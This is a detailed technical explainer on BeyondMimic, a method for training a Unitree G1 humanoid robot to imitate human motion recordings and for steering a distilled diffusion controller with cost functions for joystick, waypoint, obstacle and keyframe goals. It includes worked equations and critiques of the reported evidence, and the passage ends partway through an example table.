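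The fourth class tests style more than athletic ability. It includes the Charleston, the Moonwalk, an elderly person's walk, a change from walking to crawling, and badminton and tennis movements. A policy could make the elderly walk more stable by straightening the back and evening out the steps, but the robot would then no longer move like an elderly person. Liao and colleagues say that casual observers recognise these motions instantly. In August this was their own impression, which they had not yet tested in a study with observers.

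### Running on the robot's own computer and sensors

The tracking policies ran on the G1's own processor, without an external motion-capture system to locate the robot. Each calculation took less than a millisecond on an ordinary CPU, fast enough to keep up with the robot's estimate of its own state, which was updated every two milliseconds.

Estimating the robot's position and speed was harder. The robot can calculate both while a foot is planted, because the leg joint angles show how the body is moving relative to that fixed point. Liao and colleagues used a momentum observer, which estimates outside forces from the robot's motion, together with a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements into one estimate.

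This works less well when the robot is lying on the floor. While it gets up, its weight may rest on a knee, a hip or a forearm, but its position is estimated as if only its end-effectors, such as its feet, touch the ground. The estimate then drifts, and a policy that relies on it will correct for an error that does not exist. Liao and colleagues report that this sometimes made the robot fail.

Liao and colleagues had two remedies for motions of this kind. They either corrected the position estimate using the robot's inertial sensors and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces, or left out the inputs that depend on the estimate. They do not say which clips used which remedy. Some policies may therefore have received fewer inputs than others, which slightly qualifies the claim that every motion shared the same settings.

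The researchers attribute the good transfer to the combination of accurate modelling, limited randomisation, the choice of inputs and actions, and fast C++ software that keeps delays short. This is plausible, but they did not remove these features one at a time on the robot, so their tests cannot show how much each one contributed. They say the released code should reproduce the reported performance on other robots of the same type.

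Liao and colleagues also acknowledge in the November version that the robot tends to stumble at the start and end of motions. The training method may contribute to this, since simulated attempts start with the robot already in motion, whereas a real robot usually has to start from a standstill.

### Accuracy and human likeness

*HybridMimic* (2026), a paper from another group, tested BeyondMimic on hardware as the baseline for a new method that combines reinforcement learning with a model of the robot's overall momentum. The motions came from Carnegie Mellon's public motion-capture collection. Over three successful trials per clip, the new method's error in the position of the robot's base was about 13% smaller than BeyondMimic's. BeyondMimic was also more jittery when sidestepping. The comparison covers only successful trials, so it measures accuracy and not reliability, and it comes from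 researchers with a rival method. The project also had hardware support from Booster Robotics, so the figure may not apply to the G1, which Unitree makes. Still, a difference of 13% suggests that BeyondMimic is a strong baseline.

In the November version, Liao and colleagues report that 77 viewers compared BeyondMimic's tracked walking and running with the same movements under Unitree's built-in controller. The viewers judged BeyondMimic's movement more human-like and natural 70.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

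The study had enough viewers to rule out chance as an explanation. In the least informative case, each viewer always gave the same answer, so the study in effect collected only 77 independent opinions. Even then, if everyone made the same number of comparisons, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, which puts the lower end at about 61%. This margin covers only the choice of viewers. If the study used few videos, the result could also depend on which ones the researchers picked.

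The 70.8% figure combines walking and running, so a strong preference for one could hide a weak preference for the other. It does not cover the cartwheels, dances and kicks, but 商傳媒 reports it as if it applied to BeyondMimic's movements in general.

The comparison also favored BeyondMimic, because its policy has to reproduce a particular person's walk, while the built-in controller has to walk reliably wherever a customer sends the robot. It would be surprising if the policy trained on a human recording did not look more human. A harder test would have asked viewers to compare BeyondMimic with another system that imitates people, or with the original performer. The study does confirm that the robot keeps enough of the recordings' style for ordinary viewers to notice, which the August preprint had only asserted.

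A humanoid's gait can look human while its biomechanics differ significantly from a person's. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this across 28 walking speeds in *Biomechanical Comparisons Reveal Divergence of Human and Humanoid Gaits*, which compared people with a humanoid under a state-of-the-art controller. They argue that copying joint angles alone does not capture the principles behind human movement. BeyondMimic's tracking reward does not encourage the robot to load its legs or spend energy as a person would.

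## Distilling many skills into one diffusion model

Liao and colleagues end the first stage with a separate tracking policy for each recording. They then distill these policies into a single network that receives no reference motion.

The August 2025 version of this network generates motor commands directly. The settings and test results given first are from that version, which the latent version replaced in November.

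### Recording the trackers at work

Motion-capture data alone cannot train such a network because it contains no motor commands. Liao and colleagues therefore trained tracking controllers for a varied set of walking motions from AMASS and LAFAN1, ran them in simulation, and recorded the robot's states and the controllers' actions. The recorded motions differ slightly from the human performer's. They include the robot's small corrections and contain only poses that the robot could reach.

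The training recordings should include more than flawless walks. *PDP* (2024), a study of simulated characters, explains that a diffusion policy trained in the obvious way often produces unstable motion in tasks such as two-legged walking. Copying errors compound especially quickly in these tasks because the controller acts many times a second and no motor holds the body up directly. If a tracker never leans more than two degrees during recording, a network that copies it has no example of what to do at five degrees.

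*PDP* solves this by pushing the character off course while recording the expert policies, so the data also show how the experts recover. This is possible because an expert policy can provide the right action in any state, whereas a human recording gives no guidance once the robot departs from the recorded motion.

Liao and colleagues follow a similar procedure but add domain randomisation, which varies the simulated physics to prepare a controller for hardware. They call this the key difference from *PDP* and from Diffuse-CLoC, a later animation system that their model builds on. Both of those systems control only simulated characters.

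BeyondMimic trains the trackers with randomly delayed actions. A diffusion model has to run its network many times before it produces a command, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. A foot swinging at 2 metres a second travels 4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds. Training with delays makes the trackers produce commands that still work when they arrive slightly late, and the distilled model is trained on those commands.

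*End to End Language Action Model* (2026) describes a comparable procedure for another system in more detail. That system's training set contains 12,422 motion clips, including mirrored copies, and the trained tracker performed each one 20 times under domain randomisation. Small random offsets to the joint targets added further variety. The final data include only the successful performances, up to about 248,000 trajectories. This filter keeps near-falls from which the robot recovered but removes actual falls, so the network never learns to copy them.

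### Why states and actions are generated together

A user's goal is usually about the robot's state, such as its position or speed, but the motors need actions. Roboticists tried two simpler ways of connecting states and actions before the approach that BeyondMimic uses.

One approach is to divide the work between a planner and a controller. The planner, often a diffusion model trained on human motion, generates a moving skeleton that meets the goal, and a tracking policy tries to follow it. *UniPhys* (2025) describes one such system, CLoSD, in which a diffusion planner turns text and goals into movement for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The planner is easy to steer because it works entirely with poses, but it has no model of what the controller can do, so it may generate a turn too sharp or a step too long for the controller to follow. Liao and colleagues call this the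 planning-control gap.

Choosing how often to replan is also difficult. A planner that seldom updates its plan reacts late when the environment changes. One that updates constantly may keep switching strategies, for example between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. According to Liao and colleagues, frequent replanning had shown promise in simulation by August 2025, but nobody had validated it in the real world.

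The alternative is a single policy that maps the robot's state directly to actions. Diffusion policies of this type had worked well. DiffuseLoco gave four-legged robots smooth transitions between gaits, and PDP could follow text prompts and recover from a push in several different ways. With no separate planner, there is no gap between plan and execution. But a new goal usually requires retraining, because the policy doesn't predict states that a cost function could score. The RAI Institute's account of Diffuse-CLoC also notes that inpainting is unavailable, since an action-only model doesn't generate poses that a user could hold fixed.

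Training on many kinds of command reduces this problem without removing it. MaskedMimic, another controller for simulated characters, learned from a tracking policy with some of its own control signals randomly hidden, so it can work with various subsets of those signals. According to *UniPhys*, which compares its own method with MaskedMimic, the older system cannot plan and does not generalise to signals absent from its training.

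Diffuser, published in 2022, pioneered a way to have both properties by generating future states and actions as one sample, so a cost can act on the states while the robot executes the actions. It was designed for offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recorded experience, and Liao and colleagues describe its robustness as limited. A successor, Decision Diffuser, also modelled states and actions together, but the actions proved too fragile to use. It discarded them and calculated new ones from the predicted states with an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that leads from one state to the next. This brings back a separate component that has to achieve whatever states it is given.

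Diffuse-CLoC (2025) kept the generated actions and made them reliable by training on data recorded in the way *PDP* recommends. In the RAI Institute's examples, its simulated characters avoid fixed and moving obstacles, guide the right hand along a path while the rest of the body stays coordinated, and fill in the movement between given poses. Huang, Truong and Sreenath worked on both Diffuse-CLoC and BeyondMimic, and BeyondMimic's August model uses Diffuse-CLoC's framework. BeyondMimic extended the work to a physical robot. It described guided state-action diffusion for complex real-world control as an open problem at the time.

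This history suggests that the data mattered at least as much as the idea of joint generation. Diffuser generated states and actions together in 2022, but its actions did not work well. Joint generation became reliable for simulated bodies after researchers also had expert policies that could supply corrections in bad states.

The network generates states and actions jointly. It was trained only on matching pairs produced by the simulator, so its predicted actions tend to produce its predicted states. When guidance shifts the predicted states towards a goal, the next denoising pass adjusts the actions to match. The actions may still fail to produce those states if the shift is large enough to leave the range of the training data.

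### Training and generation

At time step t, the model generates the trajectory

τ_t = [a_t, s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}, …, s_{t+H}, a_{t+H}],

where each a is an action, each s is a state of the robot, and H is the horizon, or number of future steps. It bases this trajectory on a short history,

O_t = [s_{t−N}, a_{t−N}, …, s_t],

which contains the current state and the N previous pairs of states and actions. The history tells the network what the robot is doing now that it has no recording to follow. It may also carry some information about physical conditions, since a slippery floor changes how the body responds to a given command.

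For training, the software takes a recorded trajectory and adds random noise to it. In the usual formulation, the noised version at level k is

τ_t^k = c_k τ_t + √(1 − c_k²) ε,

where ε is random noise with the same number of entries as the trajectory, and c_k falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network, written x_{0,θ}, receives the noised trajectory, the history and the noise level, and it estimates the clean original. The subscript θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, and the 0 indicates that the estimate is of the trajectory at noise level zero. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

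L = MSE(x_{0,θ}(τ_t^k, O_t, k), τ_t).

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the estimated numbers and the recorded ones.

As an example with invented values, suppose the recorded forward speed at some future step is 1.0 metre a second, c_k is 0.8 and the random noise is −0.5. The noised value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The network receives this value along with the history, in which the robot has been walking at about 1 metre a second, and estimates the original speed as 0.9. This estimate contributes a squared error of (0.9 − 1.0)² = 0.01 to the average.

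To generate a new trajectory, the model starts with pure noise at the highest level and repeats the update

τ_t^{k−1} = α_k (τ_t^k − γ_k ε_θ(τ_t^k, O_t, k) + N(0, σ_k² I)).

Here ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current version, calculated from that version and the estimate of the clean trajectory. In the example, it is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.9) / 0.6, or about −0.37. The coefficient γ_k sets how much of that noise to remove, and α_k rescales the result. The last term adds a little fresh random noise with variance σ_k², drawn independently for each number, as the identity matrix I indicates. All three coefficients come from a fixed schedule for DDPM, the standard method.

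A model trained with a squared-error loss can choose between distinct movements, even though such a loss favours averages, because it builds each sample over many passes. At high noise levels, the network's estimate is close to an average of everything the robot might do next. The update moves the sample only part of the way towards this estimate, and the randomness in the sample tips it slightly towards one option, such as a step to the left. At the next level, the input already contains a partly formed left step, so the network's estimate is more definite. After enough passes, the sample contains one clear movement.

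States and actions have independent noise schedules, so k is a pair of noise levels, k_s for the states and k_a for the actions. The states and actions in a trajectory can therefore be denoised at different rates.

### Size, horizon and speed

The August model uses a history of N = 4 time steps and a horizon of H = 16. Policies for the G1 commonly run at 50 time steps a second. At that rate, the history would cover 0.08 seconds and the horizon 0.32 seconds, less time than a person needs to take one walking step. A goal several metres away can still influence the robot, because every new trajectory moves it a little closer, but the model cannot plan a route around a building.

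The trajectory extends 16 steps, but Liao and colleagues train the model to predict actions for only the first 8. They mask the loss so that errors in later actions do not count. The robot will have a newer trajectory long before it needs those actions, and the correct command at step 15 depends on bumps and slips that have not happened yet. States predicted further ahead are still useful because the cost functions score them.

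The network is a transformer decoder, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate the elements of a sequence to one another. It has 6 layers with 4 attention heads each, and represents each element as 512 numbers. During training, attention dropout randomly disables 30% of the connections between elements, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. The model has 19.95 million parameters, compared with billions in large image generators.

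It is still far slower than a tracking policy, which runs in under a millisecond on the robot's own CPU. Each of the 20 denoising steps requires a pass through the network, which takes roughly one millisecond. The August diffusion model ran off the robot, on an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Mobile, a laptop graphics processor.

At 50 steps a second, 20 milliseconds is a whole control step. The software therefore generates trajectories in a separate thread, so the rest of the control program does not have to wait. The trackers were trained to handle this delay. The delay also kept the researchers from making the model several times larger to improve its predictions, since each extra millisecond per pass would add 20 milliseconds in total.

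### Body positions or joint angles

A state can describe the same pose in different ways, and Liao and colleagues found that the choice made a large difference. The two descriptions they compared both include the position, linear velocity and orientation of the robot's root relative to where it is at the current moment. One adds the position and linear velocity of every body part, while the other adds the angle and velocity of every joint.

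Describing the robot by joint angles takes fewer numbers than describing it by body positions and velocities. At each step, the joint description needs 9 + 2J numbers for J joints, and the body description needs 9 + 6B for B body parts. The G1 has 29 joints, so its joint description takes 67 numbers. Its body description takes 195 if the model includes 31 body parts, the number that *OmniTrack* tracks. Over a horizon of 16 steps, the model would have to denoise more than 3,000 numbers with the body description, compared with about 1,100 with the joint description. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the body description requires a larger model and more computing time.

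They ran each version 50 times on two tasks. In the first, the simulated robot walked for 15 seconds, and once a second its root velocity suddenly changed by up to 0.5 metres a second. In the second, it had to follow joystick commands to go forward, go backward, turn left and turn right, for three seconds each. A run failed if the robot fell or didn't follow the commands.

| State description | Walking with disturbances | Joystick control |
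|---|---|---|
| Body positions | 100% | 80% |
| Joint angles | 72% | 0% |

With 50 runs per figure, these gaps are much too large to be luck, but the exact values are less certain. A policy that succeeds in 80% of 50 runs could have a true success rate from about 66% to 90%. A run also counted as a fall only if the robot's head dropped below 0.2 metres, so a robot on its hands and knees might still have passed the walking test, although it would presumably have failed to follow a joystick.

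In the walking test, the joint-angle version's 72% success rate over 15 disturbances means that it fell after only about 2% of them. A controller with that failure rate can look stable in a short demonstration, but it will still fall every minute or so if the disturbances continue.

Liao and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that add up along the body. The G1's foot is at the end of a chain of six joints, and its hand is at the end of a chain of ten, counting the waist. If the model's prediction for a hip angle is wrong by 0.02 radians, a little over one degree, and the foot is 60 centimetres below the hip, the predicted foot position is off by 1.2 centimetres. The same error at the knee, 30 centimetres above the foot, adds another 0.6 centimetres if it points in the same direction. When the model predicts the foot's position directly, an error in the hip doesn't shift the predicted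 foot position in this way. These errors also affect the motor commands, because the model generates its actions to fit the predicted states.

Body positions were easier to predict accurately and worked better in practice than the joint description, even though the joint description is more complete. Joint angles and velocities, together with the motion of the root, determine the robot's whole configuration, whereas the position of a forearm does not show how far it has twisted about its own axis. Liao and colleagues call the joint description "theoretically more Markovian", meaning that it comes closer to containing everything needed to predict what happens next.

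A model that predicts each body position separately can place a knee and an ankle further apart than the shin is long. In BeyondMimic, a shin that is briefly a few millimetres too long does little harm because the predicted states are never sent to the motors. The error would be serious for a planner whose poses another controller had to reproduce.

The joint-angle model's complete failure with the joystick needs a different explanation from its falls. The joystick cost depends only on the root's horizontal velocity, which both state descriptions contain in the same form, so the model's states could express the goal. Liao and colleagues report that the model failed quickly and abruptly, even after careful tuning. They think the controller was already fragile and guidance pushed it further out of distribution. The walking results support this, since the controller sometimes fell even without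 steering.

Liao and colleagues call the choice of state description critical for sim-to-real transfer, but they measured the walking falls in simulation, so the test is only indirect evidence about transfer. A model that cannot walk reliably in simulation is unlikely to do better on hardware, which is a good reason to reject joint angles. The test does not show whether the 100% success rate would hold on a physical G1.

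### The difficulty of moving between skills

A model that has learned several skills cannot always switch between them. In August, Liao and colleagues called this a key limitation of "current action based diffusion models". They picture a model's learned behaviour as a surface on which each skill is a curve. The robot can change skills where two curves cross, which happens when both skills pass through nearly the same state. Guidance can also move the robot to a nearby curve. If the desired skill is too far away, however, the model tends to keep performing its current one.

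Slow and fast walking share many states, so the robot can switch between them at almost any moment with a small change in speed. Walking shares few states with a cartwheel, because to start a cartwheel the robot has to turn its body, raise its arms and shift its weight in a particular order, and a normal walking step includes almost none of this.

The short horizon probably makes the problem worse, because guidance favours small changes that help immediately. Suppose a user asks for a pose from the middle of a cartwheel while the robot is walking. No trajectory resembling the training data comes close to that pose within the next third of a second. The gradient can pull the robot's hands towards the floor, but a cartwheel doesn't begin that way, and the denoising network will tend to restore an ordinary step. A stronger pull may override this correction and produce a movement the robot has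 never practised.

Walking data alone did not pose the hardest form of this problem, and Liao and colleagues left better transitions to future work.

### Compressing commands into latents

Three months later, the rewritten preprint replaced the August model with what Liao and colleagues call a "unified latent diffusion model". According to 商傳媒, a variational autoencoder compresses the robot's motor commands, and a diffusion model then generates sequences of movement with smooth transitions. The trajectory now contains latents instead of actions, and the system still uses guidance.

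An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an input, here a motor command a, into a shorter list of numbers z, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from z alone. Because z is shorter than the command, the networks must learn regularities in the commands. In walking, for instance, the movements of a swinging leg's hip, knee and ankle are coordinated, so a few numbers can specify most of the movement of all three.

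A variational autoencoder also gives the codes an orderly arrangement. Its encoder produces a mean μ and a spread s for each number in the code, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. In the standard form, training minimises

‖a − D(z)‖² + β · KL(q(z | a) ‖ N(0, I)).

D is the decoder, and the first term measures the reconstruction error. In the second term, q(z | a) is the distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to the command a. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from N(0, I), a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in each dimension. For a single number in the code with mean μ and standard deviation s, it equals ½(μ² + s² − ln s² − 1), which is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

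The random values change the code each time a command is encoded, so the decoder has to learn to give similar outputs for neighbouring codes. The KL term keeps the codes for different commands close together. In the resulting compact space, a small movement usually produces a small change in the command.

This should help a diffusion model control a robot. In the August version, any error in a generated action went directly to a motor. For the soft joint in the earlier example, with a stiffness of about 39.5 newton-metres per radian, a setpoint error of 0.1 radians changes the torque by about 4 newton-metres, a tenth of the joint's maximum. Errors across the 29 joints may also be uncoordinated. The decoder has learned to produce only commands like those the trackers used, so a slightly wrong code should give a slightly different but still coordinated command.

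Latents may also create more places where skills meet. Liao and colleagues trained the trackers separately, so two trackers can use different commands for almost the same movement. Training may push an encoder shared by all the skills to give such commands similar codes, which would bring their curves closer together in the August picture.

*Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control* (2018) reported a similar effect in a simulated humanoid, long before BeyondMimic. A policy turned codes from a latent space into movement, and joining the code sequences of two behaviours produced a seamless transition in certain cases. A smooth path through the codes can still lead to a fall if no recording passes through the states between the two skills.

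The 2018 work also examined what compression might lose. When its system failed to imitate a movement from a single example, either the encoder had produced poor codes or the decoder could not produce the movement. To find out which, the researchers optimised the code sequences directly for running, backward walking and jumping. Performance improved significantly, so the decoder could produce all three movements, even though the encoder had not given it suitable codes.

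For each new task, the 2018 system trained another policy by reinforcement learning, with the latent codes as its actions. One task was to reach a target that jumped to a new place whenever the humanoid had stayed near it for a few steps. BeyondMimic does not need this extra training because its diffusion model generates the codes and a cost function steers them at run time.

In August, Liao and colleagues blamed poor transitions on "action based" diffusion models, and the redesigned model no longer generates actions directly. In the November abstract, they credit the latent model with "seamless task switching" and with combining agile behaviours dynamically, and they make the same claims in the journal article. Neither summary mentions the earlier difficulty or calls the latent encoding its remedy, but that connection is a reasonable inference from the order of events and the wording of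 the August limitation.

Comparing the two versions cannot show how much the latents contributed, because the training data also expanded beyond walking. Recordings several minutes long also contain natural transitions, such as the steps before and after a cartwheel in a dance, so a model trained on them has more examples of how to get from one skill to another, whether it generates latents or raw actions. Measuring the effect of the latents requires training two models on the same motions, one that generates latents and one that generates raw actions.

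## Steering the model towards a new task with cost functions

Without steering, the distilled model continues the robot's movement in a way its training data make likely. A walking robot keeps walking, but in no particular direction. A user gives the model a goal by writing a cost function, whose gradient guides the denoising. The formulas and settings below come from the August 2025 version. The November version generates latents instead of actions, but a cost on the predicted states can steer it by the same reasoning.

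### From a goal to a gradient

Let p(τ) be the probability of a trajectory τ under the trained model. Guidance aims to sample from a different distribution, p(τ | τ*), which is the probability of τ given the goal. Liao and colleagues represent the goal by an optimal trajectory τ*. Bayes' rule relates the two distributions:

p(τ | τ*) = p(τ) · p(τ* | τ) / p(τ*).

The factor p(τ* | τ) expresses how well the trajectory serves the goal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The gradient with respect to τ then eliminates log p(τ*), which does not depend on τ, and leaves

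∇ log p(τ | τ*) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log p(τ* | τ).

The gradient of a log-probability is called a score. It points in the direction in which a small change to the trajectory raises its probability fastest.

The diffusion model already supplies the first score, because removing noise from a trajectory makes it more probable. At noise level k, the score equals −ε_θ / √(1 − c_k²), where ε_θ is the network's noise estimate and √(1 − c_k²) is the noise scale. In the earlier example, the noised forward speed was 0.5, the noise estimate was about −0.37 and the noise scale was 0.6, so the score is about +0.6. This pushes the speed up towards the network's clean estimate of 0.9.

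For the second score, Liao and colleagues set the likelihood of success according to the cost G_c:

p(τ* | τ) ∝ exp(−G_c(τ)).

A trajectory with a cost of 0 gets a relative likelihood of 1, a cost of 1 gives 0.37 and a cost of 5 gives 0.007. This exponential form is a convenient choice, and nobody has measured whether a robot's real chance of success falls in this way. Its advantage is that the logarithm of exp(−G_c) is simply −G_c, so the second score becomes

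∇ log p(τ* | τ) = −∇G_c(τ).

The first score keeps the movement plausible and the second lowers its cost. The technique is called classifier guidance because earlier versions got the second score from a classifier, a network trained to predict whether a sample has the desired property. A cost function is a formula that replaces this network, so the user doesn't have to train one. *EDMP* (2023), a planner for robot arms, also uses a cost function. It adds the gradient of a collision cost to the partly denoised trajectory and passes the result to the next denoising step.

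The derivation is exact only if the second score fits the current noise level. A cost function measures distances and speeds in a real movement, but a half-denoised trajectory is still partly noise. Software therefore commonly applies the cost to the network's current estimate of the clean trajectory. Early in denoising, that estimate blends many possible movements, so the cost's gradient may point in a poor direction. The estimate becomes clearer with each pass, which is one reason to apply many small nudges instead of one large one.

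### One control cycle

Suppose the robot is walking towards a target. At the start of a cycle, the software collects the robot's current state and the four previous pairs of states and actions. It must also express the target's position relative to the robot's current position and heading, because the model describes its predicted states the same way.

The software then fills a trajectory of 16 future steps with random noise. The network makes its first estimate of a clean trajectory, and a library called CppAD automatically calculates the gradient of the cost, so the user only has to write the cost formula. The software uses this gradient to shift the predicted states slightly towards the target. It leaves the actions unchanged because the cost does not depend on them. When the network denoises the trajectory again, it adjusts the actions to fit the shifted states. After 20 rounds, the trajectory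 is clean and the robot executes the first action in it.

By then the robot has moved, perhaps not exactly as predicted, so the software discards the rest of the trajectory and starts again from the new state. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

The number of actions to execute before replanning is a design choice. *UniPhys* predicts 28 steps and executes eight when it steers a simulated character to reach a goal, match a speed or avoid an obstacle. It also refines the nearest steps first and leaves the later ones noisy because they are uncertain.

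BeyondMimic starts each cycle from fresh noise, so the noise doesn't preserve earlier choices, such as which side of an obstacle to pass. The history probably helps preserve them, since a robot that has already shifted its weight to the left has more plausible ways to continue on that side.

### A joystick command

The joystick cost compares the predicted horizontal velocity of the robot's root, V, with the commanded velocity g_v:

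G_js(τ) = ½ Σ ‖V_{t′} − g_v‖²,

where the sum runs over the predicted steps t′. The gradient at each step is V − g_v, and guidance pushes the other way. If the model predicts 0.6 metres a second and the user commands 1.0, the push is +0.4 at each step.

The software scales this push before applying it. With an invented scale of 0.1, the first adjustment raises each predicted velocity from 0.6 to 0.64, which reduces the next push to 0.36. If the network didn't alter the result, 20 adjustments would bring the velocity to about 0.95. But changing only the root velocity makes the trajectory inconsistent, because the feet still take steps that suit 0.6 metres a second. The network has learned which foot positions, torso movements and actions go with each speed, so it changes them to fit the faster walk, or lowers the speed if it cannot. The user specifies only the forward and sideways velocity,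 and the model generates the body movements to match.

The formula has no term for the robot's heading, so a command with a leftward component could make the robot turn or sidestep. The training data determine which is more likely.

### A waypoint

A robot walking to a target also has to stop there. Liao and colleagues' waypoint cost therefore has a position term and a stopping term, and the distance d to the goal g_p sets the balance between them:

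G_wp(τ) = Σ (1 − e^{−2d}) ‖P_{t′} − g_p‖² + e^{−2d} ‖V_{t′}‖².

P is the predicted position of the root and V its velocity.

| Distance to target | Weight of position term | Weight of stopping term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 m | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.35 m | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 m | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The cost function barely brakes the robot until it is close to the target. When the robot is 2 metres away and walking at 1 metre a second, the pull on its position is 2 × 0.98 × 2 ≈ 3.9, while the brake on its velocity is 2 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.04. At 10 centimetres and half a metre a second, the pull falls to about 0.04 and the brake rises to about 0.8.

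The software treats d, the distance to the target, as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise, the gradient could push a fast-moving robot away from the target, because the stopping weight e^{−2d} shrinks as d grows, which lowers the cost. In the example at 10 centimetres, this effect would push the robot's position away from the target with a strength of about 0.36. With d fixed, the position term pulls the robot toward the target and the stopping term only slows it down.

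### An obstacle

The obstacle cost needs the distance from every part of the body to the nearest surface. A signed distance field, or SDF, gives this distance for any point in space, with negative values inside an obstacle. Liao and colleagues approximate each body part b by a sphere of radius r_b, so its clearance is x = SDF(P_b) − r_b. The cost adds up a barrier function over all body parts and predicted steps:

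B(x, δ) = −ln(x) if x ≥ δ,

B(x, δ) = −ln(δ) + ½[((x − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] if x < δ.

With an invented δ of 10 centimetres, one body part contributes the following at each step.

| Clearance | Cost | Push away from obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 m | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 m | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0 (contact) | 3.80 | 20 |
| −0.1 m (overlap) | 6.30 | 30 |

A plain logarithmic barrier would rise to infinity at contact and be undefined beyond it. In theory that would rule out collisions, but a noisy, unfinished trajectory often has a hand or a knee inside the obstacle, where the formula would give no direction out. The quadratic piece joins the logarithm smoothly at δ and continues through contact, so the push grows with the depth of the overlap. Because the cost at contact is finite, guidance discourages collisions without forbidding them, and a strong enough pull from another cost can outweigh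 the barrier.

*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) uses a different shape of obstacle cost. It steers a model of human motion with a target loss plus an obstacle loss, a steep sigmoid multiplied by 100. If distances are in metres, the sigmoid's push is 1,250 at the obstacle's surface but only about 0.2 for a joint 20 centimetres inside, where the function levels off. A sample that begins deep inside an obstacle could therefore stay there. BeyondMimic's barrier avoids this problem, but it also pushes slightly when the robot is far away, because −ln(x) never becomes flat.

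Any such cost can also push in an unhelpful direction. The gradient of a distance field points away from the nearest surface, and the shortest way out of a thin shelf may lead to the wrong side. *EDMP* artificially widens the thinner dimension of such obstacles, which turns the gradient so that the arm can withdraw around the shelf. It also runs several collision costs at once, each guiding its own part of a batch of trajectories, in case one cost fails in a given scene. BeyondMimic has about 20 milliseconds per trajectory and describes no comparable ensemble.

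### Filling in movement between fixed poses

The November version adds motion inpainting, in which the user sets full or partial poses, called keyframes, for certain moments. The name "inpainting" comes from image editing, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. *Flexible Motion In-betweening with Diffusion Models* (2024) cites image completion as a precedent for adding constraints to a diffusion model. *OneSteer* (2026), a more recent control system for the G1, lists keyframes and goals as inputs that BeyondMimic accepts at run time.

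Animators use two standard techniques to impose keyframes on a model that is already trained. One is to overwrite the fixed entries at every denoising step with the desired values, after adding the amount of noise that suits the step:

τ^k ← m ⊙ (c_k κ + √(1 − c_k²) ε) + (1 − m) ⊙ τ^k.

Here κ contains the keyframe values, the mask m is 1 for fixed entries and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. If a keyframe puts the right hand at a height of 1.2 metres, c_k is 0.8 and the random noise is 0.5, the software writes 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.26 into the trajectory at this step. The network then adapts the free entries to the fixed ones.

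The other technique is guidance, with the squared distance to the keyframes as the cost:

G_key(τ) = ½ Σ ‖P_{b,t′} − κ_{b,t′}‖²,

where the sum covers only the body parts and moments that the user has fixed. If the model predicts a hand height of 0.9 metres at the tenth step, the push there is +0.3. This fits BeyondMimic's framework directly, because the model predicts body positions.

Overwriting guarantees that the finished trajectory contains the keyframe. This suits animation, where the trajectory is the final product, but on a robot only the actions move the hand. If the robot could not reach the keyframe in time, the trajectory's states and actions would contradict each other. A cost instead lets the model come as close to the keyframe as it plausibly can.

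However, keyframes provide very little guidance. A hand position at one moment fixes three numbers in a trajectory that may contain more than 3,000, and the network can treat such an isolated change as noise and remove it. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (Karunratanakul, 2023) compares the problem to credit assignment in reinforcement learning, where a reward that arrives once must influence many earlier decisions. Its solution uses the denoising network itself to spread the signal from the fixed moment to neighbouring moments, without training another model.

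The poses must also be good. *Generating Detailed Character Motion from Blocking Poses* (2025) finds that neither blending in keyframes nor guiding towards them produces plausible motion from the rough poses that animators use to sketch a scene. A model that closely follows rough poses reproduces their roughness. Someone who poses a G1 by hand in software could face the same difficulty, while keyframes taken from recordings should cause less trouble. *Interactive Generative Motion Editing via Scheduled Inpainting* (2026) dynamically blends an existing animation into the generation process, with no extra training and almost no extra computation. This lets an artist extend, join and combine existing clips.

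These animation methods animate skeletons that cannot fall over. *Diffuse-CLoC* (Huang and Truong, 2025) comes closer to BeyondMimic's problem because it controls physically simulated characters, using the same pretrained model for inpainting and its other tasks.

The horizon also limits how early a robot can respond to a keyframe. With the August model's 16-step horizon, a keyframe two seconds away would have no effect until it was about a third of a second away, which may be too late for the robot to prepare. A user could add intermediate keyframes, but would then be specifying more of the movement by hand.

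### What the system composes

BeyondMimic composes behaviour in three ways, which place different demands on the model.

A user can switch from one skill to another by moving the joystick from forward to backward, or by replacing a joystick cost with a waypoint cost. The next control cycle uses the new cost function, and the network does not change. Whether the robot makes the transition smoothly depends on whether the two skills pass through similar states, a problem the August version left open.

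Skills can also blend within one movement. A robot that slows down while curving to the right may be doing something that no single recording shows, although the data include people slowing down and people turning. The model generates a trajectory rather than averaging two clips. The trajectory's short-term patterns all resemble the training data, but they may come from different recordings.

Finally, a user can combine goals by adding their costs. Adding costs multiplies the exponentials:

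p(τ | both goals) ∝ p(τ) · exp(−(G₁ + G₂)) = p(τ) · exp(−G₁) · exp(−G₂).

A trajectory therefore needs a reasonable value in all three factors. If the robot reaches the target by going through an obstacle, the trajectory scores badly on the obstacle factor. If the robot stands still, the trajectory scores badly on the target factor, and if its motion resembles no human recording, p(τ) is tiny. The following example uses invented numbers for a robot with an obstacle between it and its target.

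| Next movement | Probability under the model | Waypoint cost | Obstacle cost | Probability after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on, into the obstacle | 0.60 | 0 | 5 | 13% |
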